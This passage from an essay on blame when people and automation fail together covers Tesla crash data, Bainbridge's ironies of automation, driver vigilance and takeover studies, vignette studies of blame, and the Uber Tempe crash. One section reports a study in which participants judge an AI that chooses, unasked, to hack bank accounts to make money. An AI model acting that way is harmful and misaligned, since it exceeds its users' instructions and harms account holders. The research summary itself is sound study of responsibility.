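Tesla denied having the crash data in the Key Largo case, but Electrek (2025) reports that the car uploaded a "collision snapshot", including video, to Tesla's servers within about three minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy. According to a Washington Post story quoted by FlowingData (2025), the victims' lawyers took a copy of the Autopilot computer's contents to a hacker known as greentheonly, who within minutes found the key data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

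Tesla publicized its data within three days when the data counted against a driver, but victims who wanted to use such data against the company had to fight for years to get it. Two cases don't prove a policy, but they show why a manufacturer's control of the data matters even when everything it publishes is accurate. Elluswamy was right about the accelerator, but he did not say in his post whether the software was still steering.

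In Katy, federal investigators checked Tesla's claim and confirmed it, so it would be a mistake to dismiss a manufacturer's account just because it is convenient. The check was not completely independent, since Tesla is a party to the investigation and designed the car that recorded the data. Security cameras separately captured the car's path but could not show where Butler's foot was. Most crashes never get an NTSB investigation, and a court may then have to judge a driver on records that only the manufacturer fully understands.

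### Different people and different failures

Elish is concerned with people who take blame for failures they could barely prevent, and Nissenbaum with people who avoid answering for failures they helped to cause. Both can happen after the same accident. In Kroll and colleagues' example of the nurse and the medical chatbot, the chatbot's developer might call the dangerous recommendation an unavoidable bug. The nurse would then be a moral crumple zone, and the developer would be escaping blame by pointing at the machine.

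Which worry fits a particular person depends on how much control that person had. The operators at Three Mile Island had little, because their instruments were misleading. If Butler was awake, he could have stopped the car from speeding up by lifting his foot, which would make him a poor example of a moral crumple zone even if Tesla also deserves some blame. If he was unconscious, he had no control, and he could be blamed only for an earlier careless choice, such as driving when he knew he might pass out.

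Marquette University Law School's article supports the criminal case against Butler and criticizes the outcome for McGee, who got only a $1,000 fine and settled a civil suit for an undisclosed sum. The criticism is reasonable, since McGee admitted looking for his phone. But if prosecutors charge more drivers who say the car was in control, some of those drivers will be telling the truth. Prosecutors and defense lawyers will both need the car's data to find out which.

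## Whether a person can supervise automation well enough

People who hold the traditional view blame a driver for not watching the road because they assume she could have watched it. Elish doubts that designers give supervisors a job they can do. Psychologists and engineers have studied the problem for decades, and their results support the traditional view on some parts of the job and Elish on others.

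### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants. She observed that designers who consider people unreliable automate whatever they can, then leave the operator with the tasks they don't know how to automate. One of these is rescuing the system when it fails. The more reliable the system is, the less practice the operator gets at running it and the less reason to watch it. Yet an emergency probably requires more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong.

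The skills a supervisor loses include physical ones. An experienced operator changes a plant's output with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. An operator who has only watched for years may have become a beginner again. If he takes over and the plant responds oddly, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he misjudged his correction.

The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a process by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time.

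Bainbridge wrote, citing Norman Mackworth's experiments on vigilance, that even a highly motivated person can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

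To help people supervise machines, Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for part of each shift or practice on a simulator. If a failure would unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant. She also suspected that the most successful automated systems would require the most operator training, because they rarely need a human to step in. Carmakers, by contrast, have mostly given buyers of Level 2 cars just a manual and some on-screen warnings.

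Drivers should have two advantages over plant operators. Most still drive by hand some of the time, so they keep their skills, and a road gives them more to look at than a row of dials. The half-hour limit therefore may not apply to them. Only experiments on driving can show how much of Bainbridge's argument applies to drivers.

### Falling vigilance and wandering minds

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. Greenlee and colleagues asked people to press a button whenever they noticed a hazard during a 40-minute simulated drive. Overall, people supervising a Level 2 system did about as well as people driving by hand, but their performance fell more steeply as the drive went on. They raised more false alarms and became worse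 at telling dangerous situations from harmless ones. This supports Bainbridge's claim that watching gets harder with time, though not that it becomes impossible after half an hour.

Mind wandering is a different problem because it can start in the first minute. It is also harder to study. A car can only infer a driver's attention from her hands, head or eyes, as Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Finding windows of opportunity*.

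Many drivers in the Autopilot crashes that NHTSA investigated had passed such checks. Where video was available, drivers should have seen the emergency vehicles an average of eight seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2022).

### Drivers who hit an object they were looking at

A driver can also watch the road and still fail to act because she expects the car to deal with the problem. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments on this with 106 drivers. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analyzes 76 of those drivers in more detail.

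Each of the 76 participants supervised a Volvo for half an hour while it followed another car at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). A safety driver in the back seat played the part of the automation. The researchers had told participants to supervise continuously and intervene whenever necessary, and given them examples of what the car couldn't handle, including objects in the lane. Sixteen received written instructions and the other 60 had classroom training. Anyone who looked away too long or too often got a reminder.

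Participants could have seen the object, either a garbage bag or an inflatable car, from about 206 meters away, before the car in front hid it again. The car in front then swerved out of the lane and revealed the object about 60 meters ahead, which left participants roughly three seconds to react. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object, although nearly everyone in the experiment was looking at the road for the last two seconds. None of the 21 braked, about half never steered, and about a third never put their hands on the wheel. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel made no clear difference: 9 of the 30 under that rule crashed, compared with 12 of the other 46.

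After the drive, 95% of the 21 drivers who had crashed said they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise. All 21 were among the 46 drivers who reported high trust that the automation would handle the situation, and none of the 26 who reported low trust crashed. But the researchers asked about trust after the drive, so drivers who had just hit a stationary object may have reported high trust to explain the crash.

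Drivers hit the inflatable car (8 of 30) almost as often as the bag (13 of 46), which gives little support to the idea that some drivers thought it was fine to run over a bag. They may have assumed that nobody would let them come to harm on a test track with researchers in the back seat, and this is harder to rule out. Most of those who crashed had paid relatively little attention to the road during the preceding half hour, so some had probably made their own task harder.

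Even so, the experiment counts against the idea that clear instructions are enough. These drivers received more careful instructions than most car buyers do, and received them shortly before the test. Victor and most of his coauthors worked at Volvo Cars, so the result also matters for what manufacturers could foresee. Victor and colleagues recommended that automation either not rely on the driver at all or make it unmistakable that she has to share control.

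### Seeing a hazard and reacting late

Misplaced trust doesn't explain every slow response. Lee and colleagues had 48 drivers each complete four drives in a simulator at the University of Leeds. Each drive took about nine minutes and went through a town at 30 mph. Participants drove by hand in two drives and supervised a hands-off Level 2 system in the other two. Pedestrians sometimes walked into the road, and oncoming cars sometimes turned across it. The researchers told participants that the automation could not respond to any hazard, so they had no reason to expect help from it.

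Drivers looked at these hazards about equally early whether or not the automation was on, but they began to brake or steer between 0.6 and 1 second later when it was on. When a pedestrian came from the left, drivers in manual control typically acted about 0.6 seconds before the situation became dangerous, while those supervising the automation typically acted about 0.4 seconds after it did.

Lost awareness of the situation could explain the delay. A manual driver constantly adjusts her speed and steering to what she sees, so she is already predicting what the pedestrian will do in relation to her car. A supervisor may see the same pedestrian without making that prediction, which leaves her partly out of the loop.

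Other factors could also explain the delay. Participants had to keep the automation on as much as possible, which gave them a reason to wait until they were sure. They also had to move their hands and feet back to the controls. The delay may therefore reflect hands-off driving under these instructions more than how the mind works. But a real driver using a hands-off system faces at least the same physical delay, and at 30 mph the car travels about 13 meters each second.

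### How far a car travels during a takeover

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on how long drivers need to take back control. This time runs from the car's request to take over until the driver deliberately brakes or steers. The review cites an earlier analysis of 520 cases that found an average of 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Takeovers recorded in four manufacturers' real cars were quicker, averaging 1.14 seconds.

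A substantial minority of drivers take much longer than average to take back control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* reports that drivers generally respond faster when the situation is urgent and more slowly when they are holding a device. A fast takeover isn't always a good one, because drivers under severe time pressure tend to overreact.

At 70 mph a car covers about 31 meters a second and needs 71 meters to stop if it brakes hard, at 0.7 g. The table adds the distance covered during the takeover to this braking distance and converts the total into the time a stationary hazard must be visible, assuming the driver starts to respond as soon as it comes into view.

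| Takeover time | Distance before braking | Total distance to stop | Time the hazard must be visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.14 s (average in real cars) | 36 m | 107 m | 3.4 s |
| 2.72 s (average across published studies) | 85 m | 156 m | 5.0 s |
| 4.33 s (average for older drivers who had been reading, in one study) | 135 m | 207 m | 6.6 s |

If the hazard comes into view 156 meters away, a driver who takes over in 2.72 seconds just manages to stop in time, while one who takes 4.33 seconds reaches it at about 59 mph.

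NHTSA measured how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver in 109 Autopilot crashes. In 19, the driver would have had at least 10 seconds, or more than 310 meters at 70 mph, which is enough for every driver in the table to stop. In another 40, the driver would have had between 5 and 10 seconds, enough for the average driver but not always for the slowest. In 42, the driver would have had 2 to 5 seconds and would have needed to be quick to stop from 70 mph. In the remaining 8, the driver would have had less than 2 seconds, or under 63 meters. Nobody could stop from 70 mph in that distance, even with an instant reaction, though a driver might still swerve or hit the object at a lower speed.

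The comparison is only a rough guide, because many of these crashes happened at other speeds and a slower car needs less time and room to stop. The takeover times may also not fit Level 2 drivers, since most of the studies measured how quickly people responded to a Level 3 system's request to take over. A Level 2 driver often gets no request, which could make her slower, but she is supposed to be watching the road already, so she should be faster than someone who has been reading.

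A last-second handover is a clearer case. According to Fortune, NHTSA found that in the crashes it was investigating, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact on average. At 70 mph that leaves less than 31 meters, under half the braking distance. (An AI agent that waits for an answer to an approval prompt sets no such deadline, although its user can still trust it too much.)

### Drivers who do step in

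Drivers often take over from automation successfully, but crash investigators rarely see those cases. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected data on 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. They examined 6,206 in which the driver was following traffic or keeping to a lane, leaving out planned turns, lane changes and stops at lights.

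In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off. This is limited evidence of good supervision, because pressing the brake commonly switches the system off, and the system typically switched off only 0.08 seconds after the driver began to act.

A comparison with a model of human braking gives better evidence that drivers were watching. When a car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster than the model predicted a human driver would, the driver was more likely to take over in the next quarter of a second. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the driver took over. Wang and Zhou estimate that about three-quarters of these cases were resolved within five seconds. But in 78.5% of these cases, the two vehicles came closer to a collision in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds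 before it.

These results show that many supervisors intervene, but they don't show how often supervisors fail to, because the data include only drivers who took over. Many of the recordings also came from users of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, who may understand its limits better than most car owners do.

The track and simulator results aren't all discouraging either. In the Volvo experiments, 55 of the 76 drivers avoided the object. In Leeds, supervisors noticed one of the hazards, a pedestrian who stopped at the edge of the road, about half a second earlier than manual drivers did.

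Reminders also change what drivers do. Mueller and her coauthors, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, followed 14 people as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. None had used partial automation before. The car issued 3,858 reminders and locked drivers out of Autopilot 16 times. Quartz reports that between the first and fourth weeks, initial reminders rose by 26% while escalated warnings fell by 64%.

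Drivers learned to respond before the warnings became unpleasant. But they also looked away from the road more and spent more time on other activities, having learned how long they could get away with it. Mueller and colleagues take this as evidence that better safeguards could teach safer habits. That seems right, although 14 drivers is a small sample and this version of Autopilot checked only for steering wheel movement. About half the alerts came when the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel.

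Without strong safeguards, drivers seem to become less attentive as they gain experience with partial automation. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Volvo's Level 2 system as at the start. In a later study of three groups of Volvo drivers, one group was distracted more than 30% of the time while using the system, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*.

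### Which failures a careful driver could avoid

The traditional view is strongest when a hazard is visible for five seconds or more, as it was in over half of the crashes NHTSA measured. A careful driver who watches the road and knows that the car may not brake for a stationary vehicle will usually have time to respond to such a hazard.

The people who crashed in the Volvo experiments are harder to judge. Most drivers avoided the object, so the task was possible. But more than a quarter failed despite instructions and reminders, which is hard to attribute to a few careless individuals. A driver who watches the road but wrongly expects the car to act deserves less blame than one who is texting. A manufacturer deserves more blame if it knows how common this mistake is.

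Most people could not stop for a hazard that appears two seconds ahead at 70 mph, or prevent a crash when the car returns control in the last second. They also cannot stay attentive through months of uneventful driving without a single lapse. If two million drivers each used a Level 2 system for an hour a day and paid attention 99% of the time, their cars would still travel unwatched for a total of 20,000 hours a day. Each driver might be doing about as well as anyone could, and the manufacturer could still predict that some of those lapses would end in a crash.

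Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that a regulator who requires a task people can't reliably perform is in effect requiring them to breach their duty. This overstates the problem for supervision in general, since drivers often do step in, but it is a fair objection to any rule that demands unbroken attention.

The computer could also supervise the person. Researchers at Delft University of Technology, including de Winter, consider people "likely inadequate" as supervisors of today's driving automation. They have tested systems in which the person drives and the computer takes control only if an eye tracker detects that she is distracted. The driver would stay in practice, and the machine would do the monitoring, which Bainbridge thought people could not do.

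## Whom the public blames when a person and a machine both fail

Elish suspects that the public doesn't make fair allowance for how hard it is to supervise a machine that rarely fails, but her evidence comes from a few accidents and their press coverage. Psychologists have tested the idea with vignette studies, in which participants read a short invented case and rate how much each party is to blame.

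### Two drivers in one car

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) ran the most direct test in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. Most of the cars in their stories have two drivers, either of which can be a person or a machine. The primary driver steers, and the secondary driver watches and steps in if the primary makes a mistake. In a Level 2 car, the machine is the primary driver and the person is the secondary driver. Toyota's Guardian, which can take control from a human driver in an emergency, reverses the roles.

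The car then kills a pedestrian in one of two ways. In a "bad intervention", the primary driver is on a safe course until the secondary driver steers into the pedestrian. In a "missed intervention", the primary driver is heading for the pedestrian and the secondary driver does nothing, although swerving into the next lane would have harmed nobody. In the first three studies, participants rated how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death, both from 0 to 100, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

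In Study 1's bad interventions, the driver who steered into the pedestrian unsurprisingly scored about 64 points higher than the driver who had been on a safe course. It made no reliable difference whether a person or a machine did the steering.

Missed interventions are more like the Autopilot crashes, because both drivers fail. In these cases, people scored about 17 points higher than machines in each of the first two studies. Awad and colleagues trace the gap to the machine's score, which fell when a person shared control, even though the machine did the same thing. In Study 1, a machine that drove into the pedestrian scored 68 if another machine was supposed to be watching, but 57.2 if a person was. In Study 2, a machine that drove alone scored 75.6, compared with 59.5 for one with a human supervisor.

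This is good experimental evidence for part of Elish's theory, since adding a supervisor reduced the blame placed on the machine. Some of the drop in Study 2 is reasonable, because the supervisor was also at fault. Study 1 avoids that problem by always having two drivers, though participants may have thought of two machine drivers as one car that failed twice.

But the experiment doesn't show that the person got too much blame. Beckers and coauthors, who ran a later study, point out that the driver in Awad's story decides not to intervene. A moral crumple zone requires limited control, and a driver who could swerve but decides not to has plenty of control.

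### Why the gap shrank from 17 points to 2.6

In all five studies by Awad and colleagues, people got more blame than machines, but the gap varied widely.

| Study | Participants | Missed intervention they read about | Extra points for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 online workers | Car kills a pedestrian it could have avoided | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 online workers | The same | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 online workers | Car kills five people when swerving would have killed one | 3.6 |
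| 4 | 375 online workers | Avoidable death, presented as a news story | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 people representative of the US population | The same news story | 2.6 |

(The figures for Studies 2 and 3 cover only participants who read about a car shared by a person and a machine.)

Staying on course was not obviously a mistake in Study 3, since swerving would have killed someone who was not in danger. Participants gave lower scores overall, which left less room for the scores to differ.

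Study 4 differed from the first two studies in several ways. The story looked like a newspaper article, and participants rated only blame, not causation, and did not also read about a bad intervention. The researchers also ran Study 4 in 2019, after the first deaths involving automated cars had been in the news for some time. Any of these differences could have narrowed the gap from 17 points to about 11.

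The drop from 10.7 to 2.6 is easier to explain, because Study 5 used the same articles and questions as Study 4 only two months later. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the ranges given by the margins of error (about 6.5 to 15 points in Study 4 and about 1 to 4 in Study 5) don't overlap. The main difference was that Study 4 recruited participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, while the polling company YouGov matched Study 5's participants to the US population. On average, the YouGov participants blamed the person a little less than the online workers did (about 69 points instead of 72) and the machine a little more (about 66 instead of 61).

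It is less clear why the online workers were harder on the driver. In the earlier studies, their median age was about 33, compared with 49 for the YouGov participants, and more of them had degrees. But age and education probably don't explain much on their own, because 33 of the 40 demographic groups in Study 5 blamed the person more, and most of the groups that blamed the machine more were small. People who do online jobs for a living may be more forgiving of computers.

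Study 5 is the best guide to public opinion, and its gap of 2.6 points out of 100 suggests that the public blames the person and the machine almost equally. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will let manufacturers off too lightly, and suggest that federal safety rules may have to make up for it, as they did in the 1960s when courts blamed drivers for injuries that better-designed cars would have prevented. Such a small gap is weak support for these rules, though there may be other good reasons for them. Study 5 did not include a car with two machine drivers, so it can't show whether the wider public also blames a machine less when a person is watching it.

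### Drivers who could no longer react

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) studied blame for a driver with less control, in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*. In their story, a car that has driven itself without trouble for a long time suddenly asks its driver, Robyn, to take over. She fails to, and the car crashes.

In one of the five versions, Robyn is paying attention. In the other four, she has been distracted for either seconds or minutes, by the car's entertainment system or by thoughts of something like dinner. The researchers recruited 250 people with driver's licenses, gave each of them one version, and excluded 12 who failed attention checks.

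Participants rated the distracted Robyn about 31 points less aware of the situation than the attentive one, and those who thought she was less aware also tended to think she was less able to take control. Yet they rated her about 10 points more responsible than the attentive Robyn, and those who doubted her ability to act held her just as responsible as the others did. Participants also didn't shift responsibility to the car or its manufacturer, which scored roughly 65 and 56 points lower than she did.

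If Robyn chose to use the entertainment system, tracing supports the participants' judgment. Their judgment is harder to justify in the version where her mind wandered. Participants held her about as responsible in that version as in the one with the entertainment system, although with about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a difference of up to 10 points.

Many participants took the traditional view and explained their ratings by saying that Robyn chose to use the car and should have known that she had to supervise it. A few mentioned that people are easily distracted or slow to react, and they held her less responsible. More might have done so if the researchers had told them about studies of vigilance. Most participants also had little experience with partial automation, since 201 of the 250 rarely or never drove a car that had it.

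The ratings are somewhat ambiguous because Beckers and colleagues asked how "responsible" each party was, and deliberately let the word cover causation, duty, moral blame and legal liability. Someone could give Robyn a high score because she failed in her duty to watch the road, yet think she deserved little blame.

Zhai, Gao and colleagues (2023) also found that the reason for a driver's inattention made little difference. The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe prompted their study, *When both human and machine drivers make mistakes*, which first analyzed public comments on the case. Some commenters thought anyone supervising such a car would get bored and stop paying attention, while others thought the test driver could have stayed alert. The researchers then described the driver's error in each of these ways to participants in an experiment, and found no significant effect on their judgments.

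The driver's job did matter. Participants held a professional test driver more responsible than the manufacturer, but divided responsibility equally between the manufacturer and an ordinary driver. The distinction seems sensible, because a test driver is paid to watch the car. The equal division fits the small gap in Awad's Study 5.

### When the machine gets more of the blame

Other experiments seem to show the opposite bias. *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver* (Society for Risk Analysis, 2021) describes work by Peng Liu of Tianjin University and his colleagues. Participants blamed automation that caused a crash, and its manufacturer, more than they blamed a human driver who caused one. They also thought the crash was more severe and the victim should get more compensation when automation was the cause, whether the victim was injured or killed. Liu calls this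 "blame attribution asymmetry" and suggests that crashes caused by machines provoke stronger negative emotions.

In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) asked 198 people to read six stories in which a driver's mistake led to a crash. Some participants read about human drivers and others about machines. Participants blamed the machines more than the humans for the same mistakes, in both simple and complex traffic.

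Judges show the same tendency. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2021), 933 trial judges assigned more liability to a self-driving vehicle than to one with a human driver and treated the injuries it caused as more serious. The published version (2022) discusses several possible reasons, including a dislike of unfamiliar technology and a feeling of betrayal when a safety device causes harm. In an earlier experiment on betrayal, students awarded punitive damages more often when a fire started in a defective fire alarm than in a defective refrigerator.

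These results are compatible with Awad's. Liu, Franklin and the judges' survey compare a machine and a person who fail in separate crashes, while Awad compares a machine and a person who both fail in the same crash. If a toddler fell down the stairs, a parent might be angrier with the maker of a safety gate that broke than with a babysitter who forgot to close a working one, but still blame a babysitter who saw that the gate was broken and did nothing. Similarly, people can hold machines to a higher standard and also expect a supervisor to catch the machines' mistakes.

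To test whether supervisors become crumple zones, a study has to compare the blame given to the person and the machine in the same crash. Harsher judgment of machines still affects supervisors indirectly, because it gives a jury a reason to assign more of the fault to the manufacturer.

What people think someone could have foreseen also affects blame. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* compares matched crashes with and without a human driver. Participants blamed the autonomous vehicle more in five of six scenarios, but the result sharply reversed in the sixth, where a human driver was more likely to see the danger coming. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Not in Control, but Liable?*, report seven experiments with 2,668 participants. People held the occupants of driverless cars more responsible for a crash than passengers in an ordinary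 taxi, though neither group controlled the driving. Participants did not think the occupants had more control, but expected them to foresee what using a driverless car might lead to.

This is a form of tracing. A passenger who calls a robotaxi knows that it could crash, but she knows the same about a taxi with a human driver. It seems unfair to hold her more responsible for a crash in the robotaxi unless it is more dangerous or she has some reason to think it is.

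The difference in blame between people and machines can also disappear. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, studied cases in driving, medicine and war in which a person and a machine act independently and neither supervises the other. Across three studies with 628 participants, blame depended on who had broken a norm, regardless of whether that was the person or the machine. In the third study, the more participants blamed one, the less they blamed the other. So the extra blame that supervisors sometimes get may come from their job of catching the other party's mistakes.

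The title of Elish and Hwang's paper, *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, suggests another test, comparing blame for failure with credit for success. *Intelligence brings responsibility* reports an experiment with a driver and an AI assistant that was either active or inactive. On the study's own scale, an active assistant got 47 points more responsibility than an inactive one after a crash, and 137 points more when there was no crash. With the assistant active, the driver's responsibility was 28 points lower after a crash and 43 points lower when there was none. The active assistant therefore took more of the credit than of the blame, much as Elish and Hwang's title would predict. But it also took some blame off the driver, which a strict version of the crumple zone theory would not predict.

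People who blame a machine may also help investigators. In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) accept that blaming an AI can shield the engineers and executives behind it, but they treat public complaints as evidence of what went wrong. For example, if users say they could not change the system's decisions, its designers may have left them with too little control. A complaint from a supervisor defending herself could be just as useful, though an investigator would need to check that it was true.

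### Nurses, AI users and drone operators

Recent experiments have moved beyond cars. *In the loop, out of sync* describes two experiments from 2026, with 780 participants in total, about a patient who dies after a hospital AI wrongly gives them low priority. Depending on the version, a nurse is in the loop, is on the loop, or has no role once the system is running.

Participants held the nurse about equally responsible whether she approved the decision (in the loop) or failed to stop it (on the loop), and far less responsible if she had no role. Laypeople seem largely indifferent to the difference between approving a decision and failing to stop one, though lawyers and regulators treat it as very important.

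The second experiment varied whether the system was well designed, meaning that it responded to morally relevant considerations and that someone involved understood its abilities and limits. When the design was poor, participants held the hospital's IT staff and board more responsible, but they held the nurse just as responsible. This supports Elish more directly than Awad's stories do. The nurse has less control if the design makes errors more likely or harder to catch, yet participants made no allowance for that. The result also shows that blaming the institution more doesn't necessarily reduce the blame placed on the supervisor.

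In a different set of experiments, participants did blame the human less when the AI chose the harmful act. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told participants about an AI that hacks bank accounts. When the user ordered the hacking, participants gave the user 87 points of blame and the AI 47. When the user only asked the AI to make money and the AI chose to hack, the user got 50 and the AI 74. These last scores were almost the same when the AI also chose the goal.

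Carro and Lagnado then reversed the roles, so that an AI told a person to make money and the person decided to hack. The person received 94 points of blame, compared with 74 for an AI that had made the same decision. People therefore blame an AI for its choices, but less than they blame a person for the same choices.

In another version, the AI's developer had skipped security tests and the user had left the AI unsupervised. Including the developer lowered the user's blame ratings but hardly changed the AI's. Even describing the AI as two parts, a language model and a tool that carries out its plans, cut the user's blame from 50 points to 28, although the user's conduct was the same. Vignette studies in which participants judge only a driver and a car may therefore overstate how much people would blame the driver if they also heard about the programmers, managers and regulators.

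These results apply less to supervisors, because the users mostly gave instructions and were not failing to catch a mistake. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied supervision directly. They asked 274 people to watch videos from a delivery drone and choose what to do in ten emergencies. A second AI system grayed out options it classified as unsafe, leaving each participant with six, four, two or one. In the last emergency, every option led to a crash.

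Participants with only one option felt less responsible for the crash than those with two or more. Those with two options and those with six did not differ significantly. The people with one option could also have rejected it, but participants in all groups rarely rejected their options, and doing so would not have saved the drone. They seem to have recognized that it was not a real choice.

These studies suggest that people make allowances for someone who lacks the means to act, such as the nurse with no role or the drone operator with one button. They make much less allowance for a supervisor who has a steering wheel but has lost track of the situation. The comparison is loose, because the drone operators were judging themselves, while other people judged Robyn. But if it is right, a nominal override button could expose a supervisor to a lot of blame without giving her much control.

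Some professionals hold their own colleagues responsible even without such a button. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, surveyed 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan, about ambulances that drive themselves. They told the staff that the crew would not need to use the wheel or pedals. For a crash in ordinary driving, 21 still named the crew as mainly responsible, and eight named the system or its manufacturer. For a crash on an emergency run, the numbers were 19 and nine. The sample is tiny, and the researchers did not describe the crash or tell respondents whether the crew could have intervened, so respondents may have imagined that it could.

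### Mock jurors and radiologists

Experiments on medical malpractice resemble a trial more closely because they ask participants for a verdict. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in a patient's chest. Some participants read that the radiologist worked without AI, while others read that an AI had also examined the scan. The information about what the AI found and how reliable it was varied.

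Participants were more likely to find the radiologist liable if the AI had caught what the radiologist missed. AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post from a company that sells such software, reports that 72.9% decided against the radiologist in that situation. Telling participants the AI's error rates reduced this effect, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* A radiologist has good reason to overrule an AI that raises many false alarms, but jurors can't know about the false alarms unless someone tells them.

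In that scenario the AI was right, so only the person failed. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that mock jurors were less likely to blame the radiologist when both missed the abnormality. This contrasts with the idea that the human absorbs the blame for a shared failure. A likely reason is that the AI's failure suggests the abnormality was hard to see. A car's failure to brake for a fire truck doesn't reduce the blame on its driver in the same way, because people know that a driver who is looking can see a fire truck.

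How a radiologist uses the AI matters too. A later experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, had 282 participants. As Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* explains, the radiologist in the story missed a brain bleed on a CT scan, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan only after the AI flagged it as abnormal. In the other, the radiologist looked both before and after seeing the AI's result.

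Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist who looked once had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53% for the one who looked twice, although the mistake and the injury were the same. The researchers did not examine why, but a second look is visible evidence of effort. Drivers have no similar evidence to show a jury unless a camera records them, because careful watching leaves little trace.

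### From an invented case to a real verdict

All of these participants were judging fictional people or drones that could not hurt anyone. Awad and colleagues argue that hypothetical cases are less misleading about how people judge others than about what they would do themselves. Even if they are right, a real crash comes with photographs, a grieving family and often a statement from the manufacturer. Liu's work suggests that anger increases blame, so these details could easily change who gets blamed.

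Online samples are a more serious problem. The gap between person and machine fell by three-quarters between Awad's last two studies, when little but the sample changed. Beckers and colleagues, Carro and Lagnado, and Faas and colleagues all recruited through Prolific, another online marketplace, and half of Beckers' participants were 25 or younger. Opinions may also change as more people use the technology. A driver who has felt her own attention drift might blame Robyn less, or might think that Robyn should have known better.

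The ratings also don't translate into the percentages of fault a jury assigns. In most of these studies, participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could give both the driver and the manufacturer 70 points. Under comparative fault, those percentages have to add up to 100%.

Jurors also hear far more than a paragraph of evidence. Experts can explain how attention fails, lawyers can challenge the explanation, and the judge tells the jury what negligence means. The jurors then have to persuade one another, which could correct a hasty first impression or entrench it. Beckers and colleagues leave open whether learning about the limits of attention would change people's judgments. Researchers could test this by giving half of a group of mock jurors the research on vigilance before they deliberate about Robyn.

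## Whom prosecutors charged after the Tempe and Gardena crashes

Rafaela Vasquez was in much the same position as Robyn, the fictional driver whom participants blamed for failing to take over. On the night of March 18, 2018, she was at the wheel of an experimental Uber car in Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49. A civil jury could have divided the fault between Vasquez and Uber by percentage, but prosecutors had to decide whom to charge. They charged Vasquez and cleared Uber.

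### What Uber's car detected

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own automated driving system. Uber wanted the system to eventually drive mapped routes without help, but during testing an operator had to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and footage from a camera that faced Vasquez.

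| Seconds before impact | Uber's system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down toward her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
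| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds off braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Starts to steer away |

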